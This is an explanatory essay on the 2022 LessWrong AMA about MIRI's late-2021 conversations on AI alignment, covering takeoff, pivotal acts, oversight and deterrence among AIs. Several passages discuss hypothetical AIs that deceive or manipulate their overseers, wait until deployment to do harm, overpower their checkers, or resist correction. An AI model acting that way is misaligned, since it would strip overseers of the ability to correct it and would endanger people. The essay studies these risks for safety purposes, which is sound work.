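# The February 2022 AMA on the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

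## The 2021 conversations and the thread that followed them

In the autumn of 2021, a group of AI researchers argued in a chatroom for nearly three months about whether people can build AI far more capable than themselves and keep control of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the argument and published the logs, the last on 28 February 2022. Rob Bensinger, who edited the logs for MIRI, then opened an "ask me anything" (AMA) page on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place. Five of the researchers had said they would welcome questions there. The page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), drew about 199 comments.

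### The people

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and its staff have spent most of the time since then working on how to stop a very capable AI from destroying humanity. By 2021 he thought the effort was failing. According to MIRI's outline of the series, he believed that September that the field had made almost no progress, that he had no research idea that looked likely to change that, and that success would now require a surprise that broke his model of the world, which he deliberately exaggerates by calling a "miracle". When somebody in the thread asked about programming jobs, Bensinger replied that MIRI was hiring only a little and most lacked people with promising new ideas. He suggested that engineers try Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

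Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, were two of the five. The other three, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, had all argued with Yudkowsky in the logs. The series also ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. Its listing there, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, shows where the three worked. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research group he had founded, Ngo had recently joined OpenAI, and Shah was at DeepMind, Google's sister company. All five spoke for themselves, not their employers.

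All three critics thought the danger was real and worked on it professionally. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about how hard the problem is and what might help. Shah's disagreements with MIRI predated the series. AI Impacts lists some of them in its notes on an interview with him: he puts less weight than MIRI on crisp mathematical accounts of intelligence, has less faith that anyone will write proofs that an AI is safe, and has more faith that AI researchers will fix problems as they come up.

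### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A reader who posts as Vaniver asked how an AI could be aligned with somebody who has conflicting wishes and no settled way of choosing between them. Shah answered that this was the user's problem, and that by alignment he meant only the technical job of getting the system to do what its overseers want. It took them several comments to find out that they had been using the word differently.

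Shah gave a central place to oversight, the process by which people, with or without AI help, check and correct what an AI system does. In his rough model, a trained system does what its overseers intended only if oversight is strong enough, and nobody knows how strong it must be. The danger then depends mainly on whether the people training the most powerful systems have oversight that strong.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. P(doom) figures often depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. One reader asked for the year by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving, and for P(doom) if it arrived in that year. Shah replied "2030, 20%". The 20% assumes AGI arrives that early, so it is not his estimate over all possible dates.

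A pivotal act is Yudkowsky's term for a single large action that ends the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AI. The usual example in the thread is using tiny self-copying machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. Shah noticed that people used the term both narrowly, for something sudden and drastic, and broadly, for anything that ends the dangerous period, including an undramatic route such as a cheap alignment method that almost everybody adopts, with regulation for anyone who doesn't. He cared mainly about the broad sense, and he expected Yudkowsky to count the undramatic route as a pivotal act if it were achievable. But in Shah's experience, people who had learned the idea from Yudkowsky tended to hear the narrow sense, see no drastic act in Shah's plan, and conclude that everyone dies.

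Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the arguments are mostly about how fast it happens. Economic output is the usual measure. Shah, for instance, gave a doubling of the GDP growth rate as a sign that takeoff has begun.

### Three disputes

The main conversations ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021. Others joined for parts of them, including Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. MIRI left the logs nearly unedited so that outsiders could see what such arguments look like. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting. The series also included an essay by Yudkowsky against forecasting AGI from comparisons with biology, as Cotra had done, and a reply by Holden Karnofsky. According to one reader,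 LessWrong's word count for the whole series was 198,846.

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how difficult alignment is. Yudkowsky held that any pivotal act likely to work needs plans from a powerful non-human process that searches possible courses of events and picks the ones that score best. He called this consequentialism and thought it very dangerous by default, because training an AI to make effective plans does not determine what goals those plans serve. Ngo doubted that the concept was precise enough to yield predictions. He also thought that less general or less agent-like systems might do much of what was needed, for instance by helping with alignment research.

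*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) opens with emails about a summary of the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which Shah had drafted for his newsletter and asked both men to check. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things to somebody else. He also rejected the statement that catastrophe follows unless people find a way to constrain an AI's goals, because he didn't divide up the problem that way and the statement ruled out other kinds of solution without saying why. Ngo wanted the term "narrow AI" changed, because he meant every system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some that count as AGI. Shah is a careful reader who knew both men's views well, so other people's shorter summaries of the dispute are probably inaccurate in places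 too.

The longest argument was between Christiano and Yudkowsky, about takeoff. Christiano defended a "soft" takeoff. He thought that the essential technology already existed in systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that adding computing power over the coming decades would increase its effects gradually and fairly predictably. Yudkowsky defended a "hard" takeoff. He thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that when somebody did find out, the result would come as a surprise and very quickly gain abilities that could save or destroy the world. The two tried to make their disagreement testable. MIRI mentioned in its newsletter of 1 March 2022 that Christiano had worked out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

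Shah and Yudkowsky talked between 6 and 14 November, partly about why alignment may generalise less well than capability. A trait generalises when it carries over from training to new and harder situations. The worry is that an AI's skill at planning carries over while the good behaviour seen in training does not, which would leave a very able system pursuing something nobody wanted. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful planning is the frightening part, but he saw a real chance that it would serve a goal good enough to avoid catastrophe, even without much special effort.

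The three subjects are connected. Shah suspected that Ngo's hope of getting help from less general AI depended partly on whether progress would be gradual. Shah expected AI systems to get steadily better at planning as their rules of thumb grew less shallow. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break between rules of thumb and real planning, and on that view the safe kind of system might never become good enough to help.

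### How the thread worked

The last log went up at 19:18 UTC on 28 February 2022. The LessWrong AMA page was open by 01:13 UTC on 1 March, according to a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so Bensinger must have started it within about six hours. He said the five participants were most likely to be answering on Wednesday 2 March, but they were free to reply on other days, and Shah was still doing so a month later.

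Anyone could ask about anything, whether or not they had read the series. People without a LessWrong account could post on the Forum, and Bensinger copied their questions to LessWrong. One such question led Soares to explain why he ranks AI above engineered pandemics and other threats to human survival. He wrote that it is hard to kill everybody without trying to, and that vast sums go into building AGI while nothing comparable goes into viruses designed to wipe out humanity. The questioner then replied on LessWrong to argue against this.

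Nobody steered the discussion towards a conclusion or summed it up afterwards. One reader asked whether anyone planned to put work into a proper summary of the 198,846 words. The person who had written the short outline on MIRI's website did not plan to expand it, and hoped instead for partial responses in which people explored something in depth and gave their own view. Ben Pace, another reader, had talked with Bensinger about making a small book of the logs, but thought he probably wouldn't. Daniel Kokotajlo posted a heavily condensed version of the takeoff debate. For everything else, readers have to piece together each person's position from scattered replies. Many of these were off the cuff, and some dealt with matters that never came up in the logs.

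### Who answered what

Shah wrote far more than any of the other four. He answered technical and strategic questions, and also replied to comments that were barely questions. When Matthew Barnett asked how eight separate changes of belief would alter a researcher's priorities, Shah addressed all eight. He expected four of them, including coming to believe that takeoff would be half as fast as he thought, to have little or no effect on his work. If he came to think that powerful AI was much further off, he might turn to more unusual theory, perhaps at ARC.

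Christiano wrote fewer replies, several of them long. He guessed that the short-term bar for doing useful alignment research was about the same as for a tenure-track job at a top university, mainly because experienced people had so little time for mentoring and discussion. Shah at first set a much lower bar, saying that most people who could get into a machine-learning doctorate at any university would be worth funding if they had good mentors. But Shah added that there were too few mentors in practice, so the two views were closer than they first appear.

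Ngo posted only two short comments, so his position has to be found in the 2021 logs. In one of them, he answered a playful question from Pace about the university textbook that will one day explain how to build an AGI. Pace asked, among other things, where the book would put logical induction, a theory developed at MIRI of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved. Ngo said it would appear in a sidebar as a theoretical ideal. Christiano thought it would get little space outside specialist discussions, and Shah left it out. All three were guessing for fun, but their guesses suggest how far the critics were from MIRI's own line of research.

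Soares wrote a few substantial comments, including the one on pandemics and a long explanation of why an AI that proves theorems would not free anyone from the alignment problem. He also asked the three critics for a concrete, detailed story in which things go well. Shah responded with a document he had written a couple of years earlier, but warned that it contained little about how the AI itself would work, which he thought was the real disagreement.

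Yudkowsky's replies were mostly brief. When a student about to start a doctorate in computer science asked how someone in that position could make a difference, he replied in two sentences that he had no such advice at the moment and that it wasn't clear to him what made a difference at this point. He wrote more when a question touched on his older ideas or on what an AI's creators would end up with. Two of Pace's questions to him have no answer beneath them. Pace asked him and Soares which work by other people had changed their minds, and asked Yudkowsky what he would have to see in the world to believe that people were ready to use a "miracle" if one came.

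That left much of the arguing to readers. Steven Byrnes, who had written a proposal for AI that lets people correct it, defended the proposal against questioners and later pressed Shah on whether many well-behaved AIs could hold off a single hostile one. Bensinger and an anonymous reader then argued that point at length, using nuclear deterrence as the test case. Vaniver argued more than anyone else outside the five. He began the longest exchange in the thread by asking why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the world, while other people offered statements that were merely not absurd. Christiano and Shah both denied that this described them. Vaniver and Shah continued for dozens of paragraphs, with examples that ranged from even and odd numbers to the economics of growing meat in vats.

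## Whether AI can be aligned before it becomes dangerous

If alignment research is too slow, one option is to have AI do it. Yudkowsky thinks this fails because an AI that could do the decisive part of the work would already be able to kill everyone. In the logs, he compared asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work to asking for water that isn't wet. He thinks the danger comes from the difficulty of the work, so if ordinary training produces a system that can do it, that system will be dangerous.

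The argument also depends on the claim that training doesn't determine a system's goals. Yudkowsky defended this in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* when Karl von Wendt, a reader, asked whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that he would, from the standpoint of natural selection. Selection had optimised his ancestors over millions of generations for passing on their genes, yet he would remake the world in ways that had nothing to do with copying his DNA. Other people would benefit, but only because he happens to want them to. In this analogy, an AI's developers correspond to natural selection, not to his fellow humans. Von Wendt took some comfort from the answer, since it meant that at least one brain holds a goal that spares humanity. The analogy is weaker than it looks in one respect, because natural selection could not inspect a brain and change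 the training in response, while developers can at least try to do this with an AI.

Another reader expected a typical AGI to have some mundane goal, such as running a steel factory at a profit, and thought that killing everyone would be an expensive and risky way to pursue it. A commenter on MIRI's side replied that anyone who could reliably give an AGI that goal would have already solved most of the alignment problem, and that developers will instead get whatever goal happened to score well in training. The commenter also expected an early research system to destroy the world long before anybody put AGI to commercial use.

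Shah expected nearly the opposite. If an AI catastrophe happened, he thought it was about 95% likely to come only after deployment, though he hadn't thought about the question hard. Developers probably watch a system less closely once it is in use, and more than 99% of its inputs arrive then, so an AI waiting for a chance to do harm would probably find one then. If he is right, developers will usually have tested a dangerous system before it causes a catastrophe.

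Commenters discussed whether an AI weaker than AGI could enable a pivotal act. Bensinger confirmed that Yudkowsky thinks AGI is, realistically, both necessary and sufficient for nanotechnology, which his pivotal acts usually involve. One reader suggested training a narrow system only to predict how arrangements of atoms behave, and having human engineers use it to design the machines. Such a system would know almost nothing about people and so could hardly manipulate them. Vojta Kovarik answered that designs for tiny machines already exist and that the hard part is assembling them. Even so, he didn't see why people working with narrow AI couldn't manage some pivotal act, and nobody in the thread gave a general argument that they would fail. He supposed that Yudkowsky had tried to think of such combinations and given up, and he wanted many more people to try and to report what they found.

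### Whether a machine-checked proof could help

An anonymous reader challenged Yudkowsky on why alignment research must be dangerous. Part of the problem seemed mathematical to this reader. Inner alignment is the task of making sure that a trained system really pursues the objective used to train it. If people could state that task precisely, a theorem-proving AI might solve it. Such an AI would not need to know anything about the universe or human beings, and proving a theorem doesn't steer the world toward any particular outcome.

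Yudkowsky replied that if humans could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be far closer to survival than they are. The reader then sketched what such a theorem might look like:

∃ f : (A → R) → A such that P(f)

Here A is the set of possible actions and R is the real numbers. The function f takes a rule that scores every action and returns one action, so it is a minimal description of an optimiser. P is a safety property, for instance that f, while running, never creates other optimisers that stop it from pursuing its objective. A constructive proof would provide a working f and a guarantee that it satisfies P. The reader asked what was wrong with this approach, suggesting that perhaps humans couldn't write the statement, a proof wouldn't help much, or the search for a proof was itself dangerous.

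The answer, almost certainly Yudkowsky's, was that humans couldn't write the statement, and that the danger of the search was a side issue. He asked how anyone would state that an AGI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world, inventing whatever technology that takes. He said a person who could state that theorem would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI". The strawberries stand for a level of ability, since copying one cell by cell takes roughly the technology that he thinks a pivotal act needs. The task itself sounds harmless, so all the difficulty is in the condition that the AGI not destroy the world.

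Soares answered in more detail, considering two versions of P. Suppose first that P says that f, given a true description of which actions lead to which results, picks the best action. Such an f, written argmax, trivially exists, but knowing this doesn't help, because the definition gives no practical way to find the best action. Suppose instead that P asks for a reasonably good action within a fixed budget of computing power. Soares doubted that anyone would find that f before somebody else ended the world, but even if they did, he argued, the theorem wouldn't protect anyone. It guarantees a good choice only if f receives a correct description of the world with the actions correctly scored, and making that description is an enormous part of the job. Physicists don't have the exact laws of the universe. Even if they did, an optimiser would need a much coarser description to work with, and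 someone would still have to calculate what follows from each action and judge how good the result is. People who could do all of that could build an aligned system without the theorem prover.

He allowed that some simple mathematical question might be central to a pivotal act, but he had never heard of anyone with a worked-out theory that a particular conjecture was the only remaining obstacle.

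But the reader had meant a more modest theorem, one that would let people build an AI that definitely makes the strawberries, "almost certainly while destroying the world". As the reader understood it, nobody could build even a paperclip maximiser (the field's stock example of an AI with a worthless goal) on purpose, because training would yield something that cares about paperclips about as much as people care about spreading their genes. A method for giving an AI any chosen goal would be progress, even if choosing the right goal remained unsolved. That question deserved a reply but got none. Soares's points about describing the world still count against the idea, but his point about judging outcomes doesn't.

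Theorem provers have improved a great deal since then. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but only after people had translated them into formal language. AI now also produces computer-checked proofs of major theorems. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because nobody has stated the theorem that the reader wanted.

Soares's fourth difficulty, judging outcomes, has changed more. Language models from GPT-4 onwards can tell a good result from a bad one in most everyday cases, so some critics think MIRI should have become more hopeful. MIRI's defenders answer that they always expected a capable AI to know what people value, and that the hard part is getting it to care about those values.

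Steven Byrnes's proposal for a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off, met a similar objection. Byrnes wanted to give an AI preferences about how events unfold as well as how they end. An AI that wants humans to end up in control may disempower them temporarily, whereas an AI that wants humans to *remain* in control has no reason to do so. A reader, awenonian, objected that anybody who could safely specify "humans remain in control" would have solved alignment already. Byrnes had conceded that his proposal didn't explain how to instil a preference. He still thought it was useful, because nobody knows exactly which long-term future to ask for and corrigibility would be good enough in the meantime.

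The pessimists also think that settling for a worse outcome wouldn't make alignment easier. A reader, Yitz, asked whether a "semi-aligned" AGI, which would produce a bad but survivable future, might be easier to build. The reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, was that this is at least as hard as aligning an AI on a limited pivotal task, and that people wrongly assume they must gain something by accepting a large loss. Yitz objected that tolerable dystopias surely make up more of the possible futures than good ones do. But a wider range of acceptable futures only helps someone who can steer an AI toward them, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody can.

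### Shah's cheap method

Shah's hopes depend on an alignment method that takes few resources compared with making AI more capable, and on oversight becoming as strong as necessary. To show that some level of oversight would be enough, he imagined overseers who know everything the AI knows and can re-engineer it at will. He could not think of a convincing story in which such oversight ends in disaster.

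Vaniver suggested three ways oversight could fail even if the overseers knew everything the AI knew. Checking every action might cost so much that the safe system loses to its rivals. Someone might steal the code after the overseers found a flaw but before they fixed it. Or the overseers might like a plan's benefits so much that they approve it before noticing a serious drawback. Shah said that he had never meant the imaginary overseers to be affordable, and that theft was a separate problem. He found the third case implausible because such overseers would notice if the AI had arranged the evidence to persuade them. Vaniver thought it could happen without deceit. Operators might ask whether the AI will cure cancer, hear that it will, and go ahead without checking for other effects, much as programmers fix the bugs that crash a program and miss the ones they never wrote a test for.

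Shah dropped the example. He said he normally used it against people who believe that a malicious superintelligence can always outwit any oversight, so everyone will die whatever anybody does. The example works against that belief, but it can't show that real overseers will reach the level required, and Shah didn't claim that it could.

Shah's faith in human feedback also shows in an exchange about gliders, the small patterns that move across the grid in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. A reader argued that people who can't align an AI with a flatworm or a glider shouldn't expect to align one with humanity. Shah proposed rewarding the AI whenever the glider moves forward and penalising it otherwise. If the reader objected that Shah had chosen the glider's values for it, that was his point. He works on alignment with people because, unlike gliders, they can tell an AI what they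 want. He admitted that the scheme skipped inner alignment and the problem of overseers who don't understand what they are rewarding, which are the parts that worry Yudkowsky.

An anonymous reader of Shah's older account of how things might go well remarked that tools for looking inside an AI, if they worked, might reveal that it planned to kill everyone as soon as it could. The reader added that the tools might still provide no fix that would last as the AI grew more capable. Shah agreed that his document had no answer to this.

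The plan also needs people to behave sensibly. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, asked whether civilisation was capable of that. Shah was more than 95% confident that the big AI companies would recognise the danger and have some process for handling it. He expected regulation to help on balance, mostly because even badly designed rules were unlikely to speed companies up. If he included a military race to build AGI, he leaned towards thinking government involvement would do net harm, but he called that view unstable. He thought civilisation "pretty pathetic" compared with what it could achieve, but noted that the world mostly runs smoothly.

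Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about the people building AGI. Arnold asked about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, and whether he had chosen such a visibly fair goal partly to discourage races. Yudkowsky said he had, but he saw little evidence that AGI projects could understand the problem the proposal was meant to solve. The proposal can't stop a race if at most one project understands that problem.

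The main dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky is not over pivotal acts but over the technical question of whether anyone can find, in time, a low-overhead alignment method that still works on very capable systems. Shah expected Yudkowsky to object that such a method was magic, which nobody would get before everyone died. Another commenter, describing Yudkowsky's position, wrote that if some much weaker and safer AI were enough to end the danger, Yudkowsky would want everyone to work on that instead. He prefers drastic acts because he thinks gentler ones won't work.

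### One misaligned AI among many aligned ones

Byrnes thought this left something out. Suppose almost everyone runs well-behaved AGIs, and one secret military laboratory builds a hostile one by accident. If the hostile system can destroy all the others, a method that nearly everybody adopts isn't good enough. Byrnes had no firm opinion on whether the hostile system would win, but he believed that Yudkowsky expected it to and Shah didn't. Shah agreed that the question mattered to him, though less than whether people can align very capable systems at all.

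An anonymous reader cited Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of AI players of the game Hex. Over much of the range tested, a player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games in three. In a simple model that gives the same result, each side draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. Under this model, a well-behaved majority with nine times the resources of its opponent would win a single contest 90% of the time, but it would win ten independent contests in a row only about 35% of the time. Hex also gives both players the same kinds of move, which may not be true of war.

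Bensinger argued that attack beats defence for physical reasons, since nobody can build a shield stronger than the best shield-breaking weapon, and that more intelligence mostly gives a better chance of striking first. A reader replied that the United States and Russia coexist because neither can be sure of destroying all the other's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The reader argued that aligned AIs could similarly scatter a vast number of copies of themselves, each committed to retaliate, which would leave an attacker with little to gain.

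Bensinger thought the comparison between governments and an AI failed because governments have things to lose that an AI may not. A government cares about its citizens, and a nuclear war would leave it vulnerable to other countries. An AI could send copies of itself into space and need not care about anything on Earth. Whatever it might lose in a war on one planet would also be tiny compared with the resources the winner would go on to collect from the rest of the universe.

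The reader then argued that uncertainty would deter war. In the reader's example, war brings a 70% chance of losing nothing and a 30% chance of losing 99% of one's utility, while peace secures 60% for certain, so both sides choose peace. But war in this example is worth 0.7 × 100% plus 0.3 × 1%, or 70.3%, so an AI that maximises expected utility would attack. The reader's general point still holds if the attacker is less confident. At a 55% chance of winning, war is worth about 55%, which is less than peace offers. Deterrence between such systems would then depend on neither having a clear advantage. A world in which aligned AIs hold most of the power meets that condition only if the hostile AI is not far ahead when it appears. The reader accepted that a hostile AI that took off alone would be the main danger, and wanted heavy investment in detecting one.

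### What each side expects if alignment fails

A questioner in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* asked Christiano, Shah and Ngo what happens when an alignment method that worked on weaker systems stops working on stronger ones. Christiano replied that a method typically works until the system can outsmart or overpower the people checking it. Training mostly constrains the system's behaviour up to that point, after which very little does. He expected the AI to then drift in directions that are very hard to predict, and doubted that it would have absorbed some human values and missed others. He thought the most likely result was a universe with almost nothing in it that people directly care about.

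That is close to Yudkowsky's picture of failure, but Christiano was less sure that everybody would die. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that such systems would care enough about humans to leave them a tiny share of the universe, something like one part in 10³⁰, either because caring that little takes few resources or as part of a trade with another civilisation. He also thought it possible, at less than 50%, that the outcome would be morally acceptable for reasons of cooperation between civilisations, but mentioned that wars between aggressive civilisations could have horrifying results. He said he hadn't thought much about any of this.

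The next reply agreed with Christiano and gave numbers for the questioner's three outcomes. Shah apparently wrote it, since the question was addressed to him, Christiano and Ngo, and neither of Ngo's two comments in the thread is about that question.

| Outcome, if the method fails on stronger systems | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing of the intended goal carries over | 65% |
| Some of it carries over | 5% |
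| Much of it carries over, but something goes wrong | 30% |

These figures assume that alignment has already failed, so the 65% is not a P(doom). The writer had no explanation of how the middle outcome could happen and gave it 5% in case his model was wrong. The 30% includes some strange futures, such as one in which people become digital minds and flourish but an AI confines them to Earth and keeps the rest of the universe. He thought that nearly all civilisations like ours would end the same way, and that the percentages reflect human ignorance about which way that is, so the 65% does not mean that 65 in every 100 would end in the first row.

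### Later arguments and evidence

Three months after the thread, Yudkowsky (2022) set out his case at length in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it went wrong, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. He also argued that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act, and that humans could not check a powerful AI's plan for one well enough to trust it.

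Christiano (2022) replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI could irreversibly take power from humanity, that this could happen soon and without a clear warning, and that many alignment projects avoid the real difficulties. But he accused Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring that nobody can learn from earlier tries because the first critical try must succeed. He argued that systems will probably attempt deception before they are good at it, and that researchers can study those attempts. Christiano also thought that checking research is usually much easier than producing it, so AI could speed up alignment work well before it could overpower anyone.

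Soares gave the pessimists' answer in a later post. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly generalise very widely but its alignment doesn't. Many of the safety properties researchers had established would then break, and what they had learned from weaker systems would be of limited use. He thinks most current research neglects this problem. The argument about alignment therefore depends on the argument about takeoff, because researchers would learn much less from the early failures Christiano expects if the dangerous systems differed abruptly from earlier ones.

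In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) no longer looked to an aligned AI to end the danger and instead called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They still rejected handing alignment to AI. They allowed that fairly weak systems might help researchers see what goes on inside a model, but thought a system able to solve the whole problem would be too dangerous to trust with it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* is more hopeful. It proposes getting an AI to follow instructions in situations where failure would be harmless, preventing it from faking good behaviour there, and then making sure that the behaviour carries over to situations where failure would be a disaster. Whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves remains a key open question even for the harmless situations.

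AI now does part of the research at the leading AI companies. In an early example, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reported that a coding agent of the same name had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the family of models the agent runs on. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

As Christiano expected, there has been a period in which AI contributes seriously to research while people are still in charge. This counts against any version of Yudkowsky's argument in which AI becomes useful for research only once it also has lethal abilities. But his actual claim was about work strong enough to save the world, and no system has yet done alignment research of that kind, safely or otherwise. The evidence on oversight is less encouraging for Shah, whose plan needs oversight to keep pace with AI systems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain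 of Thought Monitorability* that a promising way of monitoring models is fragile and could be lost as developers change how they build and train them.

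## Whether to argue from one detailed future or from probabilities

Nobody could run a decisive experiment on alignment in 2022, so a lot depended on how each person reasoned about systems that did not exist yet. Vaniver's question about this reasoning began the longest exchange in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. He contrasted Yudkowsky's one coherent picture of the world with other people's statements, which seemed to him to have passed only a few shallow checks. He asked why these people so rarely spoke from their "mainline", Yudkowsky's word for the future a person treats as their leading expectation.

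Vaniver's example came from the logs, where Ngo had suggested ways politics might handle AI well and Yudkowsky had answered that such sentences don't sound like the ones in political history books. Vaniver read Yudkowsky as reporting what he expected, and Ngo as being deliberately optimistic to balance him. He allowed that other people might have equally complete pictures and be worse at showing them, or might think differently. Yudkowsky might also use narrow models like everybody else and just be more confident that they applied widely.

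Christiano replied that he does have a complete picture, but that it consists of many possible futures with probabilities attached. He thought it answered more questions than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky often declines to answer on the grounds that the future is hard to predict. Christiano's method is something like drawing random samples from a broad distribution, then drawing new ones if he notices that a sample contradicts itself.

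Shah thought that arguing from a mainline was bad Bayesian practice. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in, so keeping only one hypothesis abandons most of this method. When Shah says that something might happen, he means that it happens in a non-trivial share of the futures he considers possible. He had a mainline about whether the pavement gets wet when it rains, but saw no reason to expect one for something as uncertain as the future of AI. He anticipated the objection that no human brain can add up probabilities over a vast number of detailed worlds. He agreed that he only approximates this, by working out some worlds in detail and checking his probabilities against each other, but that still seemed better to him than considering only one future.

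Part of the dispute was about what "mainline" meant. Shah had taken it to mean a confident story in which many separate details each have a probability above 50%. Vaniver meant only the most likely hypothesis, even if its probability is low. Shah replied that by this definition he had sometimes spoken from his mainline in the logs, and that nearly every world he had described was among his ten most likely. Vaniver thought it was worth having a mainline about AI, though he didn't claim that everyone should always have one. In his view it helps in much the same way that a plan in which everything works helps a startup's founders, even if they think events will almost certainly not follow it exactly. Another commenter pointed out that someone who gives ten very different futures about 10% each could only pick a mainline arbitrarily.

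Christiano had the best explanation of why these conversations went badly. Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible futures. When somebody describes a hopeful future, he looks for where it breaks one of these regularities and considers that feature wildly improbable. The other person sees only another arbitrary detail, because every fully detailed future contains such details and is improbable. Vaniver added that it is easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict their price. Yudkowsky may seem to have one detailed future in mind because he talks about facts like the matching totals and ignores facts like the price. If that is right, the disagreement is about whether his regularities hold, and neither arguing from one detailed future nor arguing from probabilities can settle that.

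Ngo doubted that Vaniver's impression was evidence for either side, because other people look vague both to someone who knows more than they do and to someone who is overconfident. He noted that the roles were reversed when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast machine learning over the next decade. He also remarked that history books written in Yudkowsky's style would leave out sentences such as "and then we survived the cold war". Vaniver thought the forecasting case was different, because there Yudkowsky openly said that he had no special knowledge. But a person can be modest about next year's AI systems and overconfident about AGI, so Ngo's objection still applies, and Vaniver's impression is evidence only of how Yudkowsky talks.

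### Asking for one complete example

Soares agreed that people can keep several futures in mind, but said the pessimists' complaint was that people often do this by splitting the futures into properties, and then lose track of which properties are incompatible. For example, someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd can't support the claim by pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd. Soares's remedy was to regularly produce at least one concrete case that has all the properties at once. He thought almost nobody visibly tried to do this for hopeful futures with AGI.

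Yudkowsky had given an AI version of this mistake in the logs. Somebody proposes an AGI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, they imagine it handing over full instructions for building nanotechnology, and answer that it is powerful enough to save the world. When asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint, and answer that it is perfectly safe. Each answer is reasonable for the system they were imagining at the time, but they have not described any system that is both powerful and safe.

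John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explained the technique in more general terms. Somebody who models a system writes down conditions that it should satisfy, such as conservation of energy. Before proving anything from the conditions, they look for one example that satisfies all of them. Finding one shows that the conditions don't contradict each other, and helps them see which features the conditions fix and which they leave open. With an uncertain future, the conditions become things that *tend* to happen, and the example, which needn't be likely, shows that they can happen together. Shah agreed that this was very useful, though he would not have called it a mainline prediction. He said he had done it in the logs when he described using debates between AI systems as an alignment method.

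An example of a possible future with AGI can show less than an example in mathematics. A number is either even or not, but a story about the future always leaves out details, and those details may contain a contradiction. Failing to find an example also proves little, since people have often failed to imagine things that later happened.

Soares was applying this test when he asked the three critics for a story in which things go well. The story had to belong to a fairly large group of outcomes they found plausible, and to cover what people did with the first AGI systems or how they prevented a catastrophic use of one. Only Shah answered, with an old document that mostly dealt with the period before any system could kill everyone. It left out the part that the pessimists think is contradictory, and nobody in the thread supplied that part. Soares's complaint therefore went unanswered, though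 the other two critics' silence is weak evidence that they had nothing to offer.

The test applies to pessimists too. Shah had told Yudkowsky in the logs that stories of doom seemed to him just as short of detail, especially about how people would build the superintelligence and why it would be so badly misaligned. Yudkowsky responded with a scenario based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games without being given the rules. He imagined a much larger successor, trained on games, text and robot tasks, that starts to manipulate people because they affect its results. Shah was willing to accept most of this for the sake of argument, but he didn't see why Yudkowsky was so sure that good behaviour learned on safe tasks would fail to carry over to dangerous ones. Shah didn't change his mind, though the example helped them find where they disagreed.

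### Whether combining probabilities makes people too hopeful

Yudkowsky thinks that when people contradict themselves about how an AI works inside, they err toward optimism. He claims that any consistent story will give a less hopeful forecast than one gets by freely combining desirable properties. Vaniver agreed, and said he had once refused to believe Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of ranking three or more options by vote can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. He changed his mind only when he had to write out a complete voting rule and found that he couldn't.

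Shah accepted the abstract point but thought it had little to do with him. He argued that anyone who freely combined the most hopeful properties would put the chance of doom near zero, and his own estimate was far higher. He was reasoning about what training selects for, which limited what he could assume. Vaniver replied that leaving even one assumption too many open could lead someone to believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true chance was 100%. Shah answered that predicting which way such a person will err requires assuming that they are biased. He knew that Yudkowsky thought he was biased towards optimism, but he disagreed. Raymond Arnold warned that both could be right. A friend had once kept telling Arnold that he was biased when he could see that he had good reasons, and he eventually realised that he had been acting on both the bias and the reasons.

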